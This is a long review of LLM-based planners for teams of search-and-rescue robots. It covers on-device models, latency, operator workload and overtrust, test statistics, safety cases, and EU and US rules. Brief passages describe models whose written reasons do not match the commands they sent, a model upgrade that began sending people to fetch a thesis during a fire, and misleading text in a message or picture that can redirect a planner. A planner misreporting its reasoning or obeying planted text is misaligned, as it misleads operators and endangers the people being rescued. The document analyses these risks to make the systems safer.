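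A distilled model can also copy its teacher's mistakes. On eleven of the tasks, the full method succeeded 90.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers kept the unfinished missions in the training data, success fell to 45.5 per cent, because the small model learned GPT-4o's habit of repeating an action that wasn't working. When they didn't hide parts of the map, success fell to 63.6 per cent, and the model failed on missions that took many rounds.

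### Small planners in 2026

Xu and colleagues used a validator to train three open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models on plans that the validator had accepted, then had them practise by trial and error. From lowest to highest, the scores went to unreadable output, plans that broke a precondition, plans that broke a safety rule, safe plans that missed the goal, and successful plans. The 200 test problems came from four puzzle domains, including Blocksworld, with an added rule such as tightening one nut before another.

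The trained models solved between 70.5 and 76 per cent of the puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 26.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31 per cent, but neither had special training on these puzzles or was allowed to write out its reasoning. The result therefore shows that training helps a small model on a narrow set of tasks, but not that the model plans better in general.

Most of the remaining failed plans broke a precondition, so a validator would reject them. But when the 8-billion-parameter model received the validator's feedback, its success rate rose only from 74 to 77.5 per cent, which suggests it was much better at writing plans than at repairing them. In a test with a real robot arm stacking blocks, the validator accepted 19 of the smallest model's 30 plans, and the arm completed 14.

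Larger models can run on a laptop, which a rescue team could keep in a vehicle. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) compared two 14-billion-parameter models on a laptop with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the cloud, using 100 commands for service robots. With a single prompt, the laptop models sustained sequences of about six and seven actions, and Claude about 11. When a chain of prompts divided the work, the laptop models reached about 11 and 10 actions, and Claude about 14.

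### Where the delay comes from

Moving the model closer to the robot saves little time, because most of the delay comes from generating the answer. Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi (2026), in *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception*, had a humanoid robot send pictures and questions to an 11-billion-parameter model. Answers took 1,685 milliseconds when the model ran in the cloud and 1,600 when it ran on a computer in the local mobile network. Generating the text took more than 85 per cent of the time. A 2-billion-parameter model took less than half as long as the larger model in the cloud but made more mistakes. A robot also could not reach a computer in the mobile network if the nearest mast had fallen.

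A poor connection adds to the delay. In the PRISM tests, GPT-4o took an average of 3.64 seconds over a cable and 4.90 seconds when the researchers added a 200-millisecond delay to imitate a satellite and mesh link. The distilled model on the Jackal took about as long as GPT-4o over the cable. Xu's models were much slower on the Jetson, typically taking 16 to 22 seconds per plan. A planner can be this slow if other software steers the robot and the planner starts on the next step before the current one ends.

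Steering needs faster answers than that. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that turns camera pictures and an instruction into the next eight points on a robot's path. When the 4-billion-parameter version drove a robot dog, its answers took an average of 196 milliseconds from a remote server and 204 on board, though the remote times were less steady, with occasional spikes. In the team's full system, a larger language model plans the mission and breaks it into smaller goals for Qwen-RobotNav, so a robot that lost contact with the larger model could still work towards its current goal.

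### Sending the request before the signal fades

A robot whose planner is far away can choose where to contact it. Liu, Ohsita and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, let a robot ask for its next destination while it is still driving to the current one. The software estimates how long the reply will take:

waiting time = upload + time for the model to answer + download + a margin for slow answers

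It then uses a map of signal strength to choose where to send the request. The signal there must be strong enough, and the robot must be able to reach another place with a signal farther along its route after the reply is ready but before it runs out of instructions. In the tests, the model took about six seconds to answer and the robot drove at up to 22 centimetres per second, so the robot covered at most about 1.3 metres while waiting.

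In a simulated office building with weak Wi-Fi in the corridors, the robot reached its goal in 162 of 165 runs. A robot that asked the planner only after arriving at each destination succeeded in 33 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on how far apart the destinations were, because it often stopped where it had no signal. A robot that asked about every ten seconds did almost as well as the first when the destinations were six metres apart (98 per cent against 100), but worse when they were five metres apart (78 against 94.5).

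The method needs the signal map in advance, and a rescue team won't have one for a collapsed building. A robot could record signal strength on its way in, which would at least show how far back it must go to reconnect. Liu and colleagues have not yet worked out what the robot should do when it can't reach a place with a signal in time.

### Two robots without a central planner

In *HEROIC* (Chauhan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a simulated drone and a four-legged robot search for a person or object without a central planner or a shared map. Each has its own copy of an 8-billion-parameter model, and they exchange short messages in plain language, for example to report a possible sighting or ask for directions.

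Each robot has an ordinary program that runs once a second without the language model. It drives the robot, follows up sightings and reads incoming messages. The language model takes seconds to minutes per turn and can't give driving orders while the program is steering towards a target. After 80 turns the model stops taking part and the program continues without it.

The drone chooses its actions by simple arithmetic. Its software needs a target to be at least 30 pixels tall in the picture, so the drone must come within 13.8 metres of a standing person, or within 4.2 metres of someone who is 70 per cent hidden by rubble. It can't safely fly lower than six metres, so in the second case it stops searching and looks for a way in for the ground robot.

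The two robots succeeded in 84 per cent of runs, averaged over six kinds of scene, compared with 54 per cent for the best rival method. In a collapsed warehouse the figures were 82 and 21 per cent. In a search for a hiker under dense trees, a back-and-forth sweep did slightly better than their system. A run counted as a success only if both robots reached the target and stayed there together for ten seconds, so the result depended on their messages getting through. Chauhan and colleagues have yet to test the system on real robots with on-board computers and unreliable links.

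### A base that robots can leave

A storm team could combine these methods around one connected base, such as a vehicle at the depot. The base would hold the shared map, the validator, a satellite link to a large model, and a medium-sized model in case the link failed. Each robot would carry a small model. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that a large model could split up the mission and give small models well-defined jobs such as "map a parking lot", rather than questions such as "where am I likely to find a car". The optimiser could then treat a robot's computer as another capability, like its camera.

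In SPINE-HT, each robot keeps its own map and reports changes as additions and deletions, so a returning robot would have little to send. Each change would need a timestamp, or a robot returning with an hour-old sighting of the bridge could put it back on the map after Spot had reported it gone.

The base should also give each robot instructions for losing contact before it leaves:

| Robot | Work it can continue alone | What it does next |
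|---|---|---|
| Jackal | relaying radio from the ridge | stays until the base releases it or it has just enough battery to get back |
| Spot | photographing the bridge | returns to the last place with a signal and sends the pictures |
| Husky | exploring towards the quarry | turns back at a set time, even if it has not arrived |
| Drone | mapping the village | flies back into range, or to the depot if there is still no signal |

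The base would treat a robot's subtask as under way until the robot's deadline. After that, it would mark the result as unknown and could send another robot. A short deadline wastes battery on return trips, while a long one leaves the base waiting for a robot that may have tipped over.

A robot that is out of contact can't ask for help, so if its planner is left with two possible actions, it should skip that subtask or go back into range to ask. Choosing the more likely action would defeat the purpose of the conformal threshold. Finding an injured person should override the rest of the plan, but a ground robot 600 metres out of range, moving at half a metre per second, needs 20 minutes to drive back and report it. The drone could fetch the report faster if the base sent it to look for overdue robots. The report should include the photographs, because a small image-reading model can miss an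 injury, as one did in the Pennsylvania trials.

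## What do rescue workers need from a robot planner?

A photograph lets rescuers check for themselves whether a robot has found an injured person. In three small studies, researchers asked what else rescuers want from robots:

- Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, sent a questionnaire to 22 responders in eight countries, including firefighters, medics and commanders.
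- Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, held 90-minute focus groups with eight police officers from five agencies in Virginia, all with experience of searching for missing people.
- Bakzadeh, Alhaj-Bedar and colleagues (2026), in *Underground mine rescue robotic systems*, interviewed ten mine-rescue specialists, seven of whom had worked in a real mine emergency.

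The responders in the survey came through the researchers' contacts, and most already liked robots. In Virginia, the researchers took written notes instead of recording, and many of the requirements they list are their own conclusions from what the officers told them. None of the participants tried an LLM planner, so the studies show what a planner would have to provide but not whether rescuers would want one.

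### What belongs on the map

Mine rescuers first want to know the levels of methane, carbon monoxide and oxygen in the air. One rescuer told Bakzadeh and colleagues that without air-quality numbers, the other information is irrelevant. Rescuers also want the map to mark roof falls, water, refuge chambers, and whether doors are open or shut, using the symbols they know from training. A link on SPINE-HT's map shows only where a robot can drive, so a rescuer who followed it could walk into gas.

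The responders in the survey asked for the positions of people and hazards, distances to things such as a gas tank, open routes and the nearest medical help. Junior staff cared most about objects, distances and risks, while commanders cared more about risks and resources, so one map probably needs several views.

Police officers searching for a missing person first consider who that person is. They expect a child to be drawn to water, and someone with dementia to hide in a back yard or keep to the pavements. They divide the map into likely places, areas, and lines such as creeks, then revise the search after each briefing. An LLM planner could take in this information in ordinary words, but officers would need to be able to correct it as relatives and witnesses add details.

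Most mine rescuers did not want a constant stream of data. Several suggested an update every 10 to 15 minutes, which leaves time to think and brief the team, though others wanted one every five minutes. If the robot found a person, a fire or explosives, they wanted to know immediately. SPINE-HT can change its plan after every discovery, so its display would need to hold back minor changes and show urgent ones immediately. The rescuers also wanted to add things to the map themselves, such as a roof fall the robot had missed.

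### How certain a report must be

Twenty of the 22 responders in the survey gave figures for how accurate a robot's information must be. On average, they would find the information useful at 67.8 per cent accuracy and trust it at 74.6 per cent. Another responder would accept any accuracy as long as the system stated it. Some mine rescuers were much stricter, and one called a failure rate of even 1 per cent unacceptable.

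A single accuracy figure does not distinguish false alarms from missed people. Suppose a drone checks 100 buildings, five of which have people inside, and its software is right 75 per cent of the time for both occupied and empty buildings. It would find people in about four of the five occupied buildings and wrongly report people in about 24 of the 95 empty ones, so only about one report in seven would be correct. A team with a spare drone could recheck the reported buildings and catch the false alarms, but nobody would go back to the occupied building that the software had marked as empty. A rescue service should therefore set a separate, stricter limit for missed people.

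### Does a language model lighten the load?

Responders in the survey blamed mental overload on long shifts, scattered information and having to talk to many people at once. An LLM planner might help by turning a commander's goal into orders for each robot.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, tested this in simulation with ten drone operators, from novices to experts. One drone mapped obstacles, another searched for survivors with an infrared camera, and a third relayed radio. A mission failed if a drone collided with something, lost its link or flew into strong wind. Each operator tried four methods in ten disaster scenes, for a total of 400 missions. They rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about strains such as mental demand, effort and frustration.

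| Method | Missions completed | Survivors found | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the control code | 87% | 93.1% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
| Language model used directly | 11% | 68.5% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| Model with rescue knowledge and worked examples | 62% | 79.8% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| The same, with the operator reviewing each plan | 94% | 94.8% | 463 s | 28.3 |

The fall in workload from 71.2 to 28.3 is less impressive than it looks because the comparison is with writing Python code during an emergency, which drone pilots in a fire service don't do. The difference between 94 and 87 per cent success may also be due to chance. Having an operator review the plans made a much clearer difference, raising success from 62 to 94 per cent. Half of the failures without review were caused by wind that appeared during the flight, which the model could not have foreseen.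 An operator who received a weather alert could tell the model to avoid the windy area. Operators also had a lower workload when they reviewed plans than when they left the model alone, perhaps because watching the drones fail was more frustrating than correcting them.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, studied 18 volunteers, three of them with professional expertise, who planned rescue work in a simulated chemical plant. A language model broke each task into steps, and other software kept the tasks in a permitted order and assigned the robots. With this help, the non-experts planned in 48 seconds instead of 101. The volunteers rated their workload 49 per cent lower than when they planned by hand, but their measured stress, from heart rate and skin conductance, fell by only 11.2 per cent. (The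 abstract presents the 49 per cent as physiological stress.)

In Chen and colleagues' 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, one operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds, though the paper describes the operator's involvement as sparse. At the same rate per robot, a team of four would need about 76 inputs an hour, more than the four-robot estimates for most of the systems that ask for help. Leaving the operator out isn't a solution, because the average score for plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9 without human checks.

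A capable robot doesn't necessarily reduce workload. In *When robots reshape teams* (Spenceley and Mehta, 2026), pairs of young adults searched a burning virtual building with a navigator, either a person or a "robot" that a researcher secretly controlled. Both navigators performed equally well, and participants rated their workload about the same with each. The lower workload in the other two studies may therefore come mostly from removing laborious manual planning.

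### How much training is realistic?

Giving robots orders in ordinary language still takes practice. As Chen's volunteers trained for longer, their success rate rose from 59.4 to 78 and then 87.6 per cent. None of these studies establishes how many hours a rescue service could spare for training, but the Virginia officers described chronic understaffing, and one said even small reductions in workload matter. Zhou and colleagues conclude that operating the robots should require no technical expertise.

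Rescue workers may find it harder to remember the training than to complete it. Only an estimated 15 per cent of certified American mine rescuers have ever worked in a real mine disaster, so a crew that used a planner only in disasters might go years without using it. Police search for missing people much more often. A realistic approach would be a short course followed by regular use in these searches and in drills, so that crews have used the planner on real missions before they need it at a collapsed building.

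### When people follow the robot anyway

The operator's review protects a mission only if the operator notices bad plans. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed a guide robot to a meeting room. The robot led some of them to the wrong room first. Smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door they had come in by. The volunteers followed it even if it had performed badly earlier. They questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed its directions toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

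These volunteers were escaping from a building, not directing robots, and people don't always follow a guide robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, 2023) mentions simulations in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to an operator's job. The 135 participants saw a quick series of aerial pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to recall the mark on one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed with each answer at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than guessing. They never learned which answers were right, and a rescuer who crosses a building off a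 search list on a robot's advice may also not learn for days whether the advice was right.

By contrast, *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on military ethics, found that no participant who received advice from a robot described following it blindly, and several questioned whether a machine could understand morality. But this evidence comes from participants' written accounts of their decisions, whereas Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people changed their decisions. People may also defer more readily on questions of fact than on moral ones.

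A robot that talks well can earn more trust than its performance justifies. In a pilot study by Heron and Lau (2026), *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, people solved puzzles with a talking robot. One version encouraged them and offered help when they seemed stuck, while the other mostly answered questions. People trusted the encouraging version more but did not reliably solve the puzzles any better. A language model's fluent replies could have the same effect on a tired operator.

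Asking operators to decide before they see the planner's suggestion might not be enough, since Holbrook's participants decided first and still changed their minds. A rescue service could instead measure how much protection its operators' review provides by planting faulty plans in drills and counting how many the operators catch.

### Reasons an operator can check

Operators can catch a faulty plan more easily when they can see the reasons for it. Ji's software shows a short summary, the model's written reasoning on request, and the code that the drones will run. Ji and colleagues did not report how often operators read the reasoning or whether it matched the code.

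The reasons a model writes for its plan may not be the ones that produced it, just as GPT-4o-mini's reply about rejecting an order did not match the command it had sent. Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the relevant fact in the model's input. Suppose the model writes that a robot should map the school first because a child is missing there. If engineers remove the report of the missing child and the plan stays the same, the child was probably not the deciding reason.

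Ordinary code can explain its decisions more dependably than a language model because it can display the exact calculation or rule it used. SPINE-HT's optimiser could show that sending Spot to the crushed car and the Jackal to the crossroads had the lowest total cost. Its validator could show the operator the error message it already sends to the model, such as "no known path to the quarry", and add the age of the map entry.

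Chen and colleagues go further by writing the mission's rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for the order of events. A typical rule is that whenever a robot observes one event, a specified response must eventually follow. The software turns the rules into a diagram of the mission's stages, with arrows showing the permitted next steps. The operator can see which stage the robots have reached, and the software can detect when the mission can no longer be completed within the rules. In a trial with eight robots in a miniature chemical plant, the robots had to rescue casualties first, then deal with the major fires, then the minor fires and a leak. A similar rule would have sent Spot to the person before the barrel in SPINE-HT's chemical-spill mission.

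The word "eventually" in a rule sets no deadline, so a rescue three hours later would still satisfy the rule. The diagram shows only the order of the tasks, so the operator also needs the photograph to see why the software identified somebody as injured.

### Who answers for a missed person?

Police commanders must be able to explain afterwards why they searched one area before another. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the software record every change to the plan: what changed, the evidence that prompted it, what remained uncertain, and who approved it and when. In the storm, part of the record might look like this:

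| Time | Decision | Evidence | Still uncertain | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | reject driving to the village | Spot's photograph of the missing bridge deck | whether there is another crossing | validator |
| 14:12 | send the drone to find a crossing | the rejected route | depth of the water | operator |
| 14:31 | keep the school on the search list | drone saw 70% of the grounds and found nobody | the other 30% and the inside of the building | commander |

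The record should also include suggestions that people rejected. If a planner suggested searching a cellar and the commander refused, reviewers would need both the suggestion and the reason for refusing it.

None of the three studies of rescuers settles who should be held responsible if a search misses a victim. Mine rescuers wanted the final say over the robots, and one said, "data—yes, decision-making—no". This suggests the commander would remain responsible, as in a search without robots, whatever the law adds. But an operator who approves something every five seconds can't examine the evidence each time, and a record with that operator's name beside every decision would make the checking look more careful than it was.

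A fairer arrangement would let the software approve routine moves within limits the commander has set, and require a named reviewer to look at the pictures before the team stops searching a place. If the camera failed to show someone under the rubble, the record would show what the reviewer had been able to see.

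## What tests and laws would a planner have to pass?

A commander who lets software approve routine moves needs to know how often the planner gets them wrong, and the field trials so far give only a rough idea. SPINE-HT completed 14 of its 16 outdoor missions, or 87.5 per cent. Its success rate over a very long series of similar missions could be anywhere from about 62 to 98 per cent.

The range comes from asking how far luck could have helped or hurt. If each mission succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

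chance of exactly *k* successes in 16 missions = *W* × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(16 − *k*)

where *W* is the number of ways to pick which *k* missions succeed (120 when *k* is 14). If *p* were 0.617, the chances of 14, 15 and 16 successes would add up to 2.5 per cent, so a planner worse than that would rarely do as well as SPINE-HT did. If *p* were 0.984, a planner would do as badly as 14 or fewer successes only 2.5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call the range between these two values a 95 per cent confidence interval, because ranges calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95 times in 100.

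A short record without failures also proves little. If a planner fails a share *f* of its missions, the chance that it completes *n* missions without failing is (1 − *f*)^*n*. A planner that fails 1 per cent of the time would complete all of 100 missions more than a third of the time. The chance drops below 5 per cent only at 299 missions, so a planner needs about 300 missions without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. The table gives the numbers for other targets. The last column assumes 19 minutes per mission, the average for SPINE outdoors.

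| Failure rate to rule out | Missions, if none fails | Missions, if one fails | Robot time, if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 4 hours |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 9 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 19 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 95 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 948 hours |

A national agency could afford the testing in the 1 per cent row, even with the days needed to recharge robots and reset the site. The mine rescuer who called a 1 per cent failure rate unacceptable would need something closer to the last row, which no field programme is likely to pay for.

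### Why old results expire

The table treats every mission as an independent test, but 300 runs in one office park would mostly measure how well the planner handles that office park. All 16 of SPINE-HT's outdoor missions took place in a single office park. It stayed open during the trials, so the robots met real people and vehicles, but they faced no flooded roads or collapsed walls. The confidence interval applies to missions like those 16, so it can't be used to predict how the planner would perform in a collapsed clinic.

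Changing the model causes a similar problem. Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as SPINE-HT's planner, so their 14 successes are not evidence about a planner that uses a different model. A current model would probably plan better, since GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4.1 in the test by Corrêa and colleagues. But an upgrade can make some things worse. The newer Gemini Flash model was better at route-finding but began sending people to fetch a thesis during a fire.

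Small drops in the success rate take many missions to detect. If an upgrade cut the rate from 95 to 90 per cent, doubling the number of failures, engineers would have to run more than 400 missions with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing. They could run that many only in simulation, which is useful if the simulator predicts what happens outdoors. SPINE-HT completed 22 of 24 simulated missions, a rate close to its outdoor one, but there were too few missions in either setting to show that the simulator predicts outdoor results well.

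### Stairs, gaps and eye charts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked with emergency services to develop standard tests for rescue robots, which the standards body ASTM International publishes. In a typical test, an operator works out of sight of the robot and drives it repeatedly over an obstacle that anyone can build from timber, such as a gap, a flight of stairs or uneven blocks that imitate rubble. Other tests measure radio range, battery life or the smallest letters an operator can read through the robot's camera. In the drone tests, pilots have to line up the camera with the inside of a bucket and read the mark at the bottom. Because every robot is tested on the same apparatus, a fire department can compare products and check its own crews.

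None of the established test methods measures planning from language. The closest is an ASTM test in which an operator uses a robot to search an unfamiliar, random maze with rough floors. It scores the robot, the controls and the operator together, but the operator does the planning. The DARPA challenges measured more autonomy, though every team knew the mission in advance.

The existing tests would still help an LLM planner. SPINE-HT gives its model a short written description of the robots, in which the Husky is rugged and the Jackal has a strong radio. The tests could supply measured limits instead, such as the steepest slope each robot climbed reliably, and the validator could then reject a route that was too steep for the robot.

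### A trial that a planner could fail

A test of planning would need an unfamiliar site and a mission the developers didn't write. The organisers could borrow a rescue training ground, ask the developers to freeze their software, and only then have fire and police officers write the orders. The planner would start with an outdated map. During each mission the organisers would interfere:

- they cut the radio link at times that the teams don't know;
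- they block a road after a robot has mapped it;
- an actor playing a casualty walks into a building that the robots have already searched;
- they include an ambiguous order, to which the right response is a question, and an impossible one, to which the right response is a report that there is no way in.

The most important comparison is with what rescuers would otherwise do. One team would use the LLM planner, while a normal crew would steer the same robots by remote control on the same missions. A third team would choose behaviours from a menu and let an ordinary optimiser assign the robots, to test whether the language model adds anything. A second LLM planner would be worth adding only after these teams were included. Most published trials compare LLM planners with one another or with an expert who already knows the best plan, so they can't show whether a fire department should switch.

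Crews can't repeat a mission at a site they have seen, so each method would need a different crew for the same mission. The crews would swap methods between missions so that the best crew doesn't always use the same one. Suppose an LLM planner and a remote-control crew each attempt the same 60 missions. Both succeed in 40 and both fail in 5, so those 45 missions don't show which is better. The planner alone succeeds in 12, and the crew alone in 3. If the methods were equally good, each of those 15 missions would be like a coin toss, and a split of 12 to 3 or wider, in either direction, would happen about 3.5 per cent of the time. The result would therefore be fairly good evidence for the planner.

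Success alone is too crude a measure, however. Independent scorers who don't know which method produced each result should record missed casualties, places wrongly reported as searched, lost robots, the time taken to reach each casualty and staff hours. They should also record near misses, such as a dangerous command that the validator stopped. Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they can reveal a problem long before 300 missions have passed.

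### Arguing that a planner is safe enough

No realistic trial could cover every storm, so engineers in other dangerous industries combine test results with reasoning in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses a common definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given place. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers divide one main claim into smaller claims until they can support each with evidence. They often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence.

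The main claim has to be narrow. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming the versions of the system and the model, the tasks, the robot and its tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over what, and how much risk is acceptable. For the storm team, it might be: "With this version of the planner, these four robots and an operator who approves every new plan, an outdoor search after a storm exposes people to no more danger than the same search by remote control." Below it would come claims like these:

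| Claim | Possible evidence | What the language model makes hard |
|---|---|---|
| No command that breaks a written rule reaches a robot | tests or a mathematical proof of the validator | little, since the validator is ordinary code |
| The planner understands its orders | trials with orders from outside officers | people can word an order in endless ways, and no test covers them all |
| The team learns when a subtask fails | trials with deliberate failures | the model can read a report of failure as success |
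| The operator catches bad plans | faulty plans planted in drills | fluent reasons can make a bad plan look sound |
| The evidence still applies | repeated tests after each change | a supplier can replace or withdraw an online model |

The second row is the hardest. Engineers normally list the ways a part can fail and test each one, but nobody can list every way a model might misunderstand an order. Hazard lists from existing standards help only partly. Obi and colleagues based SafeGate on ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, and ISO 12100, a general standard for assessing machine risks. Neither deals with the danger of leaving someone in a burning building.

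Using a second language model to check the first may add little evidence of safety if both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 5 per cent of bad plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad plan in 400 gets past both, but if both misread the same sentence in the same way, as many as one in 20 could. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence without considering such shared causes of failure.

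*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for a related kind of system, SimLingo, which drives a simulated car from camera pictures and instructions in ordinary language. Yu and colleagues listed five functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing. They worked out what would happen if each function failed in each situation, and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. Car makers already do this kind of analysis, but Yu and colleagues also included the instructions that are safe to follow, so their argument has one branch for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones.

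The second branch matters for rescue work too, because a planner that refused every order would pass any test of the first. A rescue version would also need a third branch for asking for clarification when an order is ambiguous, which was SafeGate's weakest point. The SimLingo case covers only a car in a simulator, and its evidence comes from the system's own documentation and results, so it is more useful as a template than as proof of safety.

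Safety-case templates suit disasters because every site is different and nobody has months to write a new safety case. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) presents a general safety case for small drones, with the variable parts left open for software to fill in for each drone and flight. These drones have no LLM planner, but a rescue service could use the same method, filling in the terrain, robots and radio conditions at each site.

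There is little guidance on how to check a model's reasoning. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (2025), which deals with language models on search-and-rescue drones, describes "cognition envelopes" that stop a model's decision if it conflicts with outside evidence or would use too many resources. There are no standards for defining or testing these envelopes comparable to the mature ones for safety envelopes, which limit things like a drone's height. No published safety case appears to cover an LLM planner for a team of rescue robots.

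*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends updating a safety case after incidents and whenever the robot or its surroundings change. In a disaster the surroundings change by the hour, so the most useful part of a safety case may be a short list of conditions under which the operator must take back control.

### What European law would demand

European Union law will soon require much of the evidence found in a safety case, though it doesn't use that name. Under the EU's AI Act, a system can be "high-risk" in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It may be a regulated product that an outside body has to assess, or a safety component of one. Or it may have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include dispatching emergency services, setting priorities for dispatch and triaging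 emergency patients.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed duties that were due to start that August, partly because technical standards weren't ready.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for new systems with a use listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028, at the latest | new AI requirements in the EU's machinery rules |
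| 2 August 2030 | AI Act duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

A fire service that bought a high-risk planner before December 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply, unless the supplier significantly changed the design in the meantime. Replacing the language model might well count as such a change.

Whether an LLM planner is high-risk depends on what it does. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classifies a wildfire tool that recommends where to send staff as high-risk, even though people make the final decision. It exempts a commander's display that gathers casualties' positions and body temperatures from responders, rescue robots and drones, because the display only arranges facts.

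SPINE-HT sets priorities as well as arranging facts. For example, it sends Spot to a chemical barrel before an injured person. A supplier could argue that sending a robot isn't the same as dispatching an emergency service, and the draft contains no example that settles this. The wildfire example suggests that the planner would be high-risk if it also recommended where crews should go or ranked casualties by urgency. National law decides which organisations count as emergency services, though the draft mentions search and rescue bodies as a possibility. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

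The supplier of a high-risk planner would have to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure against attack. It would also have to design the planner so that people can oversee it, and account for their tendency to rely on it too much. An "approve" button would probably not be enough if tests showed that operators pressed it whatever the plan. Since most planners use another company's language model, the supplier would also need a written agreement with that company about the information and technical access it will provide. The amended Act exempts the makers of many free, open-source components from this duty, but not the makers of general-purpose models, so the supplier would still need an agreement if it used a downloadable model.

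Testing with real casualties would be difficult. The Act allows trials in real conditions before a system goes on sale, but it generally requires participants' informed consent, which someone unconscious under rubble can't give. Drills with volunteers avoid this problem. The draft guidelines exclude simulators that only train responders from the high-risk rules, so crews could practise with a simulated planner well before the real one met those rules.

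### Robots as machinery

Ground robots also fall under the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which applies from 20 January 2027. It has stricter assessment rules for machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and whose behaviour can evolve. An LLM planner might avoid these rules if it only chose destinations while ordinary code prevented collisions, and if the model stopped learning before delivery.

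The July 2026 amendment gives suppliers another argument, because software used only for automation, convenience or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component. But the exclusion doesn't cover software whose failure would endanger people, and a planner's failure might. Sending a robot to the wrong place is harmless if it reliably stops for people and water, but if it can't detect floodwater, the planner's choice of route affects safety. A supplier would therefore have a much stronger argument if each robot had a good independent safety system.

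The amendment also moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies in full, and told the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules instead. That should spare robot makers from satisfying two sets of rules for the same machine. The change probably wouldn't help with a planner that is high-risk because it ranks casualties, since that classification depends on how the planner is used, not on the robot.

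The machinery rules already require a mobile machine with an autonomous mode to have, where relevant, a function that lets a supervisor monitor and stop it remotely. This may be a problem for rescue teams, because a supervisor can't monitor or stop a robot exploring a cellar out of radio contact, and working out of contact is one of the main reasons to give a robot a planner.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

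In the United States, the ordinary rules for small commercial drones (Part 107) require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight and limit each pilot to one drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive both rules, and public agencies can also fly under separate authorisations. The storm team has one drone, so the one-drone limit would not affect it until it added another, but the line-of-sight rule would apply as soon as the drone left for the village.

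A proposed FAA rule, Part 108, would replace case-by-case permission for drone flights beyond the operator's sight with a standing set of conditions. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the American think tank CSIS, lists emergency response among the uses the rule could change. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025, and an executive order set a deadline of 2 April 2026 for the final version, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). That deadline passed without a final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under White House review on 3 December, four days before a separate deadline set by Congress.

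As proposed, Part 108 would place most of its requirements on the organisation that flies the drones, which would have to train its staff, keep detailed records, protect its systems against cyberattack and put some employees through government security checks. None of these requirements would forbid a language model from choosing destinations. The cybersecurity requirement would matter most for a language-model planner, because misleading text in a message or picture can change what it plans to do without anyone breaking into the computer.

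The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances, though not when arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport. After a flood, a volunteer might land an old helicopter on a road, with no transmitter and little chance of seeing a small drone. Ryan notes that the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. A language model that takes several seconds to answer can't be relied on to prevent one, so the drone would need its own means of detecting aircraft and permission to abandon the planner's route without asking.
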